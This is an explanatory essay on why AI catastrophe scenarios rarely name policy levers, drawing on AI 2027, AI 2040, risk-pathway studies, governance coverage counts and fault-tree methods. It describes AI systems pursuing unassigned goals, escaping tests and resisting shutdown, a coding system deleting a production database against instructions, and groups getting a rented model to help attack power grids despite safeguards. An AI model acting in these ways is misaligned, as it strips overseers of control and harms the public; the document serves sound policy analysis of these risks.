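# From AI risk scenarios to policy levers: why the link is so often missing and how to find it

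## Risk scenarios, threat models and policy levers

AI risk scenarios are step-by-step accounts, written by researchers, companies and think tanks, of how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. In some, criminals use an AI model to attack a country's infrastructure. In others, AI systems escape human control, or people gradually hand over one decision after another. Lawmakers and agencies have produced hundreds of documents on AI in the United States alone, but these often have little connection to the scenarios. A detailed scenario may not identify who could have prevented the disaster, and a bill on AI may contain no measure against it.

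### Terms

A *risk scenario* describes events in order, like a story. A *threat model* is a more compact description of who or what causes a harm, by what route, and with which capabilities. A *control point* is a step in a scenario that outsiders can see and block, or make much harder, before the harm occurs. A *policy lever* is an action that changes the odds of a harm and that a named body has, or could be given, the power to take. The table applies each term to the same invented example, a cyberattack on a power grid.

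| Term | A sentence of that kind |
|---|---|
| Risk scenario | Five people rent access to an AI model, use it to find a flaw in the software that runs a regional power grid, and black out the region in midwinter. |
| Threat model | Small groups without expert hackers can disable power grids through software flaws if a model they can rent is able to find and exploit such flaws. |
| Control point | The group must send its requests through the model provider's servers, where the provider can notice them and close the account. |
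| Policy lever | Congress could empower the Commerce Department to fine any provider that lets unidentified customers use a model which has passed a set test of attack skills. |

Only the sentence about the lever gives an official something to do. It specifies who acts (the Commerce Department), with what legal power (fines under a new statute) and when (an unidentified customer gets to use a model that has passed the test).

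Naming an actor and an action is the easy part of finding a policy lever. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), researchers gave lay people short harm scenarios, set in the United States five years ahead, and asked for pairs of a stakeholder and an action. They collected an average of 48 pairs for each type of impact. Many participants named fairly specific stakeholders, such as legislators, newspaper editors or Meta. The researchers excluded pairs that could not become policy, such as a proposal that families and friends hold interventions for people addicted to AI-generated content. A lever also needs a legal power and a trigger, which even a good pair may lack.

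"Threat model" is a disputed term. It comes from computer security, where there is always an attacker. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) avoids the term because some dangers from AI involve no clear threat actor. The definition above says "who or what" so that it also covers an AI system or an economic process that nobody directs.

### Three running examples

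Chin maps pathways from an initial hazard to the final harm. Three stories adapted from these pathways differ enough to test any proposed policy lever.

In the *misuse scenario*, a small group uses an AI model hosted on its developer's servers to find flaws in the software that controls power and water across a large region. The group uses the flaws to shut both off for weeks. Chin compares this to Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly disabled 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, so there is a precedent for software alone causing physical damage.

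In the *loss-of-control scenario*, a company hands most of its AI research to its own AI systems, which design and train their successors. The successors come to pursue goals that nobody gave them, and the company's tests don't detect this. By the time staff notice, they can no longer correct the systems or shut them down.

In the *gradual scenario*, firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and ministries and armies follow. Over the years, people lose their influence without any attack or breakdown, because employers and states no longer depend on their work.

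Official texts use "loss of control" for very different events. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compares two leading definitions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines it as the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, requires that the AI operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control." A coding system recently wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions. The European definition, read broadly, covers that event, but the other clearly does not. Stix and colleagues think the Code's drafters never intended such a broad reading. A legislator who wants to attach a duty to "loss of control" would still have to choose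 between the definitions, though the running example is severe enough to meet either one.

### Five documents, three questions

A fixed sample of five documents of different kinds gives a rough sense of how often published accounts of catastrophe identify a policy lever. The questions for each document are who acts, with what legal power, and on what trigger.

The Statement on AI Risk is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023 and that hundreds of researchers and company heads signed. It calls for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, but doesn't specify who should act.

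In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems grow more capable with each generation. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and wrote two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown." They state that the story is not a recommendation because they were aiming at accurate prediction, so the actions of officials in it are forecasts rather than policy advice.

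Chin comes closer to linking risks to policy levers. He sets out pathways for six catastrophic risks and lists measures for the features the risks share, such as customer identity checks where the harm is intentional. He mostly does not say who should carry them out. For sudden loss of control, he writes that developers should halt work on a model at an appropriate point, for example when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. This partly defines a trigger, but he does not specify the level or who would order the halt.

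*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), the most recent and longest of the five, separates three end states (extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent loss of human influence) and requires separate evidence for each link in the chain leading to them. Its chapter on prevention covers capability tests, limits on autonomy and access, layered authorization, monitoring, recovery planning and international coordination. This is a sensible list of functions, but it includes no specific body, statute or threshold. The closest it comes to a trigger is the principle that graver possible consequences call for stronger authorization.

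Apollo Research's *Playbook* is used here as an example of threat models from institutes and laboratories. Stix and colleagues recommend that policymakers restrict where AI systems operate, what resources they can reach and what they may do without permission. They call for special care in "high-stakes" settings, namely critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. They also cite existing laws, including California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents. But the executive summary treats these laws as background, and none of the steps it recommends relies on a power they grant.

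| Document | Who acts | With what legal power | On what trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk | Nobody named | None | None |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | No recommendation made | No recommendation made | No recommendation made |
| Chin | Mostly left open | None | One, loosely: automated research nears dangerous levels |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Broad classes, such as developers and regulators | None in the chapter on prevention | A general principle, no threshold |
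| Stix and colleagues | Policymakers in general | Existing laws as background | Use in a high-stakes setting |

Five documents can illustrate the gap but not measure it, because a different selection would have produced a different table. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), for example, specifies both an actor and a trigger for the danger in the loss-of-control scenario, which shows that it is possible to supply them for this subject. The paper came out of a two-day workshop of 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government. They agreed on how the risk might arise, on two thresholds, and on four recommendations that frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) should follow before crossing them.

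There appears to be no count of how many published scenarios name an actor, a power and a trigger. The closest is the literature review behind the *Playbook*, in which Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost, and four of those ended in human extinction, where the cost is unusually easy to estimate because everything is lost. A scenario can meet this standard without containing a policy lever, since the standard covers only the outcome. Still, an agency that has to weigh the cost of a rule against the harm it prevents could do little with the other 28 scenarios.

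Many measures for reducing AI risk have already been proposed. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) lists 831 of them, drawn from just 13 documents. Experts also broadly agree on who ought to act. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists over three rounds, respondents assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors," a group that includes governments, regulators and standards bodies. A statute must specify much more narrowly who has to act. Most accounts don't specify which body should take which measure at which step of a risk scenario.

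The link between risk scenarios and policy levers may be missing partly because researchers divide the work. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* describes a field in which some research clarifies problems, some maps the options and some makes concrete proposals. A scholar can clarify a problem well and leave the rest to colleagues, who may not take it up.

### The view from the law's side

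One can also start from the rules and check which risks they address. In an April forum post, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 governance instruments against 29 subcategories of risk. The instruments include the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law; the Bletchley Declaration, a statement by governments; and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a company's own safety rules. A score of 0 means the instrument doesn't mention the risk, 1 means it mentions the risk in a preamble or a list of principles, 2 means it contains specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 means audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body back them.

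The mean of the 609 scores is 0.64, below the score for a bare mention. When Franklin groups the 29 subcategories into eight domains, 58 percent of the cells score 0, 30 percent score 1, 10 percent score 2 and 2 percent score 3. Nearly all the 3s belong to two European laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Monitoring models for deceptive behavior (relevant to the loss-of-control scenario) and safeguards against the decay of human skills (relevant to the gradual scenario) are among the subjects with almost no coverage.

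These figures are rough. Franklin chose the instruments and scored them alone, although he published the scores with the excerpts behind them. He writes that no company document earns a 3 on any subcategory, yet he gives Anthropic's policy an average of 2.3 in two domains, which is possible only if some subcategories did earn a 3. Averaging across instruments also makes the gap look wider than it is. Nobody expects the Bletchley Declaration to regulate labor markets, and one well-enforced law can deal with a danger that 20 other texts ignore. A fairer figure for each risk would be the best score of any binding instrument. That would raise the numbers, but perhaps not by much for catastrophic risks, because the AI Act, the most comprehensive binding law in the set, averages 1.3 on alignment and control and 0.5 on security and conflict.

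*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger count, covering 684 enacted and proposed US federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 2026. For each of 24 risks, it counts the documents that mention the risk and those that give it "good coverage," meaning explicit measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more. Three of its categories are close to the running examples.

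| Running example | Nearest category | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 112 | 48 (43%) |
| Loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 38 | 10 (26%) |
| Gradual | Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 (25%) |

Ten of 684 federal documents, about 1.5 percent, set out detailed measures against AI systems that pursue their own goals. Coverage of the gradual scenario is weaker than its row suggests, because the scenario also involves neighboring risks. Sixteen documents mention the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, but none treats it in detail. Twenty-one mention the concentration of power, and one treats it in detail.

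The study measures how detailed a text is, not how well it is enforced, and it counts bills that never became law. It also leaves out general laws that apply to AI, so it can miss real protection, especially in heavily regulated fields such as finance and health care. An AI model classified the texts after a trial against human reviewers on six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which built the underlying map of about 1,000 documents, warns that this method tends to credit coverage wherever governance language appears. If that happened here, the true counts of detailed measures are even lower.

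Franklin and Hung et al. used very different methods but explain the pattern in much the same way. Franklin concludes that rules follow the tools institutions already have, rather than the size of the risk. Safety tests and disclosure duties already exist, so the risks they suit get attention. Hung et al. find that coverage is thin where harms are complex, indirect or cumulative, or where it is unclear who is responsible. The gradual scenario has almost all of these features, which suggests that some scenarios lack policy levers partly because lawmakers have no familiar way to address them.

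The order of work matters when turning a risk scenario into a policy measure. An author has to settle the scenario's purpose first, because a scenario used for forecasting must meet different requirements from one used for planning. The author then breaks the scenario into steps and looks for a control point, a step that outsiders might be able to influence through computing power, access or legal liability. Only then can anyone draft a rule that specifies who acts, what power they have and what triggers its use. Finally, the author chooses when and in what form to present the analysis.

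## Deciding whether a scenario is a forecast, a warning or a plan

Writers sometimes leave policy levers out of a risk scenario deliberately, usually because of the scenario's purpose. A forecast describes what people will probably do, including their mistakes, and a warning is meant to convince people that a danger is real. Both can succeed without a lever. A plan needs one because it sets out what somebody should do.

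### Reasons for leaving levers out

Kokotajlo and colleagues released *AI 2027* as a forecast in April 2025. They wrote the story one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They wanted predictions concrete enough that people could check years later who had been right. A forecaster should include a policy lever only if officials are likely to use it, because including a measure they are unlikely to adopt makes the forecast worse, even if that measure would prevent the disaster.

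The team also distrusts forecasts that double as advocacy. In a footnote reproduced in the forum exchange *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they write that people sometimes mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. They deny doing this and say they hope their story doesn't come true. SE Gyges replies that readers broadly took it as a recommendation. That reading is hard to avoid when the story has two endings and the team calls one of them more hopeful. On its blog, the AI Futures Project, the small research nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, ranks being correct first, writing clearly for a wide audience second, and reaching powerful groups "maybe third."

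*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) "does not make specific policy recommendations" for a different reason, which is its mandate. Governments initiated these reports at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England because they wanted a shared base of evidence for their decisions. More than 30 countries and international organizations, including China, India and the European Union, nominated members of the advisory panel. Sayash Kapoor, a prominent critic of catastrophe forecasts, belonged to the writing group, and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, reviewed the text informally. Keeping all these people involved would probably have been much harder if they had also had to agree on a policy.

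Bengio and colleagues want to help officials with what they call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They review the known ways of managing the risks and leave the choice to governments. Some readers nonetheless think their report makes recommendations. For example, IISD titled its news item about the 2026 edition *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

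Employers can also impose restraint. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Singer and Munga, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment web page presenting the report, carries a notice that Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy. Its scholars can still recommend measures in their own names. Company staff may have less freedom. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo could not speculate freely in public while he worked on OpenAI's policy team.

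US tax law limits lobbying by charities. As PolicyRisk's *Nonprofit Lobbying Limits* (2026) explains, a charity risks its tax-exempt status if lobbying becomes a substantial part of its activities. It can instead choose fixed spending limits and pay a 25 percent tax on anything above them. These rules may make some charities cautious, but they cover attempts to influence legislation, and a charity can still study what a good law would contain. They are therefore a weak explanation for why a scenario leaves out even which agency could have acted.

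Division of labor probably explains more. Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, had earlier founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. The forum post *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* observes that most governance research is still several steps away from policies that anyone could implement. Another post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, proposes judging work in AI governance "by minds moved, not by clever papers." The two complaints are compatible, because an advocate who gets a meeting with a legislator still needs something specific to ask for.

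### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project moved from forecasting to recommending policy between 2025 and 2026. In its October 2025 post *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the team called *AI 2027* a descriptive forecast and announced that its next big project would be prescriptive, showing how the US government should act as AI rapidly grows more capable. A "policy playbook" would argue for the recommendations. The team wanted a scenario as well as a playbook because it believes that many proposals turn out not to work when someone tries to describe them in practice.

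Scenario scrutiny tests this belief. The writer takes a policy and writes a plausible story in which somebody adopts it and the world gets better as a result. At each point the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium," meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. The writer then asks "what if" questions, such as what happens if the head of an AI company secretly wants to be a dictator. Whenever the story stops making sense, the writer has to change the policy or drop it. The post describes six weaknesses that this method can expose.

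| Weakness | Example in the post | What the story would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to values that nobody opposes | "Democratic, multinational" development of advanced AI | What this looks like in practice |
| Bad analogy | Retraining workers, as in earlier waves of automation | Where they go if AI can also do the new jobs |
| Unexamined consequences | Beating China to advanced AI | What the winner does with a lead of one year |
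| Optimistic assumptions | An international safety agreement | Why countries that want to break out don't |
| Inconsistency | A joint US-Chinese pause | How each side checks on the other |
| Missing the main problem | Legal liability for AI developers | Why it would restrain a company in the middle of a race |

The inconsistency came from the team's own draft. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. Then they noticed that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. So earlier in the story they added a crash program to develop it, which also changed what they wanted governments to do now.

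The misuse scenario shows how the test works on a smaller measure. Suppose Congress lets the Commerce Department fine any provider that rents a model with dangerous attack skills to unidentified customers. Providers start checking identities, but the five would-be attackers still want to black out the region, so they buy a stolen identity or look for a model they can download and run on their own machines. The scenario's author must explain why these routes are harder, or extend the law to cover them. For small measures like this one, the team also suggests asking how far the author has to change the most likely story before the measure makes a difference.

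The team lists several drawbacks. A story takes longer to read than a list of principles, which matters to a busy official. It also hides how confident its writers are, since it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalizes AI "with 38% probability." Readers may argue over details that don't matter. An author who has written everything out may feel more certain while still being confused about the parts the story glosses over. On this point, the post mentions a finding from psychology that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them.

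The team thinks the biggest risk is that people plan for a single story. A story of ten steps, each 80 percent likely if the previous ones have happened, has only about an 11 percent chance of unfolding as written. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the team saw perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of AI systems developing the particular goals they have in its scenario, because exact goals are so hard to predict. A measure that works only against an AI with those goals would therefore probably be useless. The team's remedy is to write several scenarios and favor policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds.

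Passing the test is a minimum requirement. The post compares it to the blueprint a building firm has to submit with its bid, which lets the client reject unrealistic plans but doesn't win the contract on its own. The test also depends heavily on the person applying it, because the author decides what counts as plausible. One reader objected that governments often act on ego or whim, so a story in which each country calmly pursues its interests could mislead. The post does allow for actors who don't follow their incentives, if the author explains why.

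### From *AI 2040* to the Senate

*AI 2040*, published on July 9, 2026, proposes an international deal to delay AI far smarter than humans until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the plan as "a recommendation, *not* a prediction." On the scenario's own site (AI Futures Project, *AI 2040*), they recommend that governments adopt the plan and don't expect them to do so, but they present the effects that follow its adoption as predictions.

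This division determines which criticisms are fair. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that suits them. The plan would therefore face a serious objection if China had no reason to sign or if the deal would collapse sooner than the team predicts, but not merely because Washington is unlikely to be so wise. A reader of the announcement raised another objection, arguing that the team had left its political assumptions unstated and had overlooked the possibility that the US government would take over the AI companies.

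The team thinks scenario scrutiny is rare because policy advocates have little reason to do it. Testing a favorite proposal may reveal embarrassing problems, and testing a rival's takes a lot of work for little rhetorical gain. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo wants the plan to serve as a minimum standard, so that anyone who hears a politician's AI proposal can ask whether it leads to an outcome at least as good.

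On September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reproduces his five-minute talk, which begins with a short version of the loss-of-control scenario. He gave about a 50 percent chance that AI companies would automate their own research by the end of 2028, and warned that people would then depend on AI-written explanations to understand what was happening.

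He asked for much more transparency, complaining that METR, an independent evaluator, could investigate only one of several incidents involving rogue groups of AI agents and had only six days on the premises. He also asked for computing power to be moved away from automating AI research. Recent estimates suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their compute for AI research and development, and he proposed cutting this share to, for example, 10 percent. He argued that this would slow the race toward automated research and free up compute for safety research and cheaper services for customers.

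The request about compute comes close to a policy lever. It is aimed at two companies, includes a number and has a test of success, since progress toward automated research should visibly slow down. Kokotajlo also said that the US government should intervene, but in the spoken testimony he didn't specify which agency should do so, under what law, or when the limit would take effect. A drafter would also have to define research compute so that a company couldn't meet the limit by relabeling its experiments as product development. The request is still much more specific than anything in *AI 2027*.

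### Can risk estimates guide policy?

A request like this depends on a judgment that the catastrophe is likely enough to justify the burden. Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan think nobody can make that judgment well enough to base policy on it. They argued this in July 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology.

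Narayanan and Kapoor start from political legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and in a liberal democracy that justification shouldn't rely on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials ban the open release of AI models because a forecaster gave a 10 percent chance of extinction, they must be able to explain that estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do so.

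An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents of similar drivers, but extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but neither is a basis for predicting whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A good theory can replace past cases, as it partly does for asteroid impacts, which follow physical laws. No comparable theory exists for AI risk, which depends on technical progress and government decisions. Estimates of that risk therefore rest on personal judgment and are, in the essay's words, "feelings dressed up as numbers."

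Estimates of AI risk differ greatly. In a months-long tournament in 2022, AI experts and experienced forecasters estimated the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade each other.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Practiced forecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few of them changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even the best forecasting record is almost no evidence of skill with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a common way of grading forecasts, their average scores differ by only about ε², where ε is the 0.01 floor. Detecting so small a difference reliably would take on the order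 of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million.

The figure is that large partly because the two forecasters in this example answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both in similar ways. With the other assumptions unchanged, a rough calculation then gives about a hundred thousand questions, or about a thousand if every event had a true probability below 1 percent. The conclusion still holds, because nobody has a record of a thousand settled questions about anything resembling human extinction.

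Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. The logarithmic scoring rule may also push estimates up, since forecasters receive an infinite penalty if they give zero probability to something that then happens. Officials may also misread the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. And if officials apply cost-benefit analysis, even a 1 percent risk to billions of lives could seem to justify stopping AI development.

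They accept forecasts of measurable milestones, such as AI's effects on the economy, and don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic activity. But they want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They think restricting AI development doesn't meet these criteria, and they expect it to increase the risk.

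Other researchers have conceded some of these points. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) says that forecasting works best for events with a probability between about 5 and 95 percent and may not suit extreme risks. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold, depending on how researchers asked the question.

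The same survey also includes the reply that educated guesses are unreliable, but they are what everyone has to work with. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) illustrates the point with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers warned of disaster without large statistical trials to draw on. Doing nothing is also a choice, so an official can't escape the uncertainty by waiting. Joseph Carlsmith defends numbers on more modest grounds in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He put the risk of such a catastrophe by 2070 above 10 percent, and he gave a number mainly because it communicates his view better than "significant risk" and makes it easier to disagree with him productively.

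In a reply to the essay, Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcast's host accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. This criticism seems misdirected, because they accept in principle that one can assign probabilities to unique events and object only that these particular estimates lack support. Aryeh Englander made a better point in a comment on their website, then called AI Snake Oil. He asked how they can be confident that restricting AI would increase the risk if the risk is so uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't support their prediction about the effect of restrictions.

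The longest reply is AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from July 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor had distinguished "speculative" risks, whose true probability might be zero, from risks like nuclear war. The team answers that estimates of nuclear war are just as subjective. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The team also points out that in early March 2020, some commentators thought a global COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it required several unproven assumptions. The team thinks people who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were sure they were safe.

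These replies show that governments sometimes have to act on poor estimates, but they don't make any particular estimate reliable. A measure that makes sense at a 10 percent risk but not at 0.1 percent still depends on a number that nobody can defend well. A scenario's author should therefore state how the case for a lever changes if the risk is much lower than expected.

Kokotajlo's request for transparency doesn't depend on a particular estimate of the risk. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), members of both camps jointly supported transparency about safety measures, independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They consider these measures useful whether AI develops slowly or quickly. Kokotajlo's proposed cut in research compute depends much more on such an estimate, even though he also promised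 lower prices.

### Fair demands on each kind of document

Some documents fit none of the three purposes. For example, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* from the UK's Government Office for Science describes five different futures to help officials explore what each would mean for their work. Like the International AI Safety Report, it helps people prepare for decisions but doesn't make those decisions for them. The table lists different standards for each kind of document.

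| Kind | Example | Fair to demand | Unfair to demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | *AI 2027* | Dated predictions, probabilities for the main steps, a later check against events | A policy lever |
| Warning | Statement on AI Risk | A definite harm and reasons to take it seriously | A draft rule |
| Review of evidence | International AI Safety Report | A balanced account of the risks and of how well known measures work | A choice among the measures |
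| Set of possible futures | GO-Science's scenarios | Futures different enough to show where a policy would fail | A verdict on which one will happen |
| Plan | *AI 2040* | An actor, a legal power and a trigger, plus an account of what follows | Proof that officials will adopt it |

When a warning's authors use it to support a particular law, readers can reasonably expect it to explain how that law would stop the danger, as they would of a plan. Forecasters who also want officials to act can publish a separate plan, although the AI Futures Project took 15 months to produce one.

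## Breaking a scenario into steps and finding a control point

To write a plan, an author has to break the scenario into steps, because officials can only act on particular steps. Safety engineers have done this for nuclear reactors and aircraft for decades, and AI researchers have recently borrowed their methods.

### From a story to a chain

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists what a well-formed scenario should contain: an initial hazard, the conditions that must hold beforehand, the events in causal order (including what people do), the points where safeguards may hold or fail, and the final harm. Written this way, the misuse scenario becomes a chain of five steps.

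1. A developer rents out a model that can find serious flaws in industrial software.
2. Five people open an account and get the model to help them despite its safeguards.
3. They find a flaw that the region's utilities haven't fixed.
4. They break into the utilities' networks and reach the computers that control power and water.
5. They shut off both, and the operators fail to restore them for weeks.

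An *event tree* starts from one event and follows it forward, branching wherever a safeguard may hold or fail. Here it could start when the group opens its account. The tree would then branch in turn on whether the provider notices the group, whether the utility fixes the flaw in time, whether its staff detect the intruders, and whether they can restore supply within days. If the attack ends at the first safeguard that holds, the tree has five endings, and the catastrophe happens only in the one where all four safeguards fail.

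A *fault tree* starts from the catastrophe and works backward through its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. A blackout lasting weeks requires an unfixed flaw AND a way into the control network AND a slow recovery. The group could find the flaw by renting a model OR downloading one OR hiring a skilled hacker.

Fault trees help analysts find *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. This tree has three, one for each way of finding the flaw. All three include the way into the network and the slow recovery. Only one includes the rented model, so a measure that affects only rented models leaves two ways to cause the blackout.

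A *bow-tie* diagram places a fault tree to the left of a critical event and an event tree to its right. Touzet and colleagues sketch one for the moment when people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. The left side shows barriers against losing control, such as adversarial testing, limits on compute and tools for examining a model's inner workings. The right side shows ways to limit the damage, such as internationally coordinated shutdown protocols. In the loss-of-control scenario, staff can no longer shut the systems down, so a lever would have to work on the left side.

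### What a second route does to a lever

An invented example shows how much substitutes matter. The figures are illustrative and do not estimate any real risk. Suppose an attack has four necessary steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, where each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012, or 1.2 percent.

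A measure that halves the probability of any one step halves the total, to 0.6 percent. Now add a second route that is independent of the first and has a 1 percent chance of success. The attackers fail only if both routes fail, so their chance of success is

1 − (1 − 0.012) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.0219, or 2.19 percent.

The same measure now reduces the total only to about 1.59 percent, a fall of 27 percent. Even a perfect block on the first route would leave a risk of 1 percent. The measure is even less effective if the attackers can try only one route and know which is better, because they would switch from the first route to the second once the measure takes effect.

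| Situation | Risk before | Risk after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route | 1.2% | 0.6% | 50% |
| Two routes, attackers try both | 2.19% | 1.59% | 27% |
| Two routes, attackers pick the better one | 1.2% | 1.0% | 17% |

A policy lever that blocks one route to an outcome is less effective when other routes stay open. An author can either close those routes too or look for a step that all routes share, since halving the probability of a shared step halves the total probability of the outcome.

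The multiplication also goes wrong if experts estimate each step separately and ignore what the steps have in common. An AI model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Two steps that each succeed half the time will both succeed in 25 percent of attacks if they are independent, but in 50 percent if the same skill decides both. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), most current models of AI risk assume independence, and the assumption is rarely justified.

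### Chin's six pathways

Chin traces each of his six risks from a hazard through an event to a consequence, then marks where measures could go. "Upstream" measures act on the source of the risk, often the AI model itself, and "downstream" measures act closer to the harm.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Where measures could go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model with relevant skills | Someone releases an agent | Mass injury and death | Upstream, by limiting biological design tools; downstream, by making a pandemic less likely or less severe |
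| Cyber offense | A model with attack skills | A cyberattack | Damage to infrastructure, supply chains or peace | Upstream, by limiting the model's skills; downstream, through better defenses and damage control |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction | Almost entirely upstream |
| Gradual loss of control | AI with general abilities | AI displaces human labor | People lose autonomy | Mostly downstream, by managing AI's integration and meeting people's needs |
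| Environmental | Energy-hungry data centers | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm | Upstream, through efficiency; downstream, through clean energy and carbon removal |
| Geopolitical | Tension between states | Almost any trigger | War | Mainly diplomacy, outside AI development |

Even this simple mapping narrows down who could act. An AI regulator could do something about cyber offense, but most of the work on gradual loss of control would fall to people who run labor markets and welfare systems. Gradual loss of control is hard to address upstream because the hazard is capable AI, which is also what people want from the technology.

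Chin maps only one example per risk, so his diagrams don't show how many other routes lead to the same harm. They also contain no probabilities. They can show a reader where a measure might go, but not which of two measures would reduce the risk more.

### Quantitative models of AI misuse

SaferAI designed its own method to supply such numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, begin by choosing scenarios and breaking them into measurable parts. They estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators of AI ability such as benchmark scores, ask experts how that ability would change each part, and combine the answers. In a companion report, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, the expected yearly damage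 is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

They break down the chance of success with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access. An attacker has to succeed at every tactic in the model. A tactic may include several techniques, and the team treats them differently depending on whether the attacker needs all of them, needs only one but can try them all, or can try only one. The last two cases correspond to the two-route rows in the table of invented figures.

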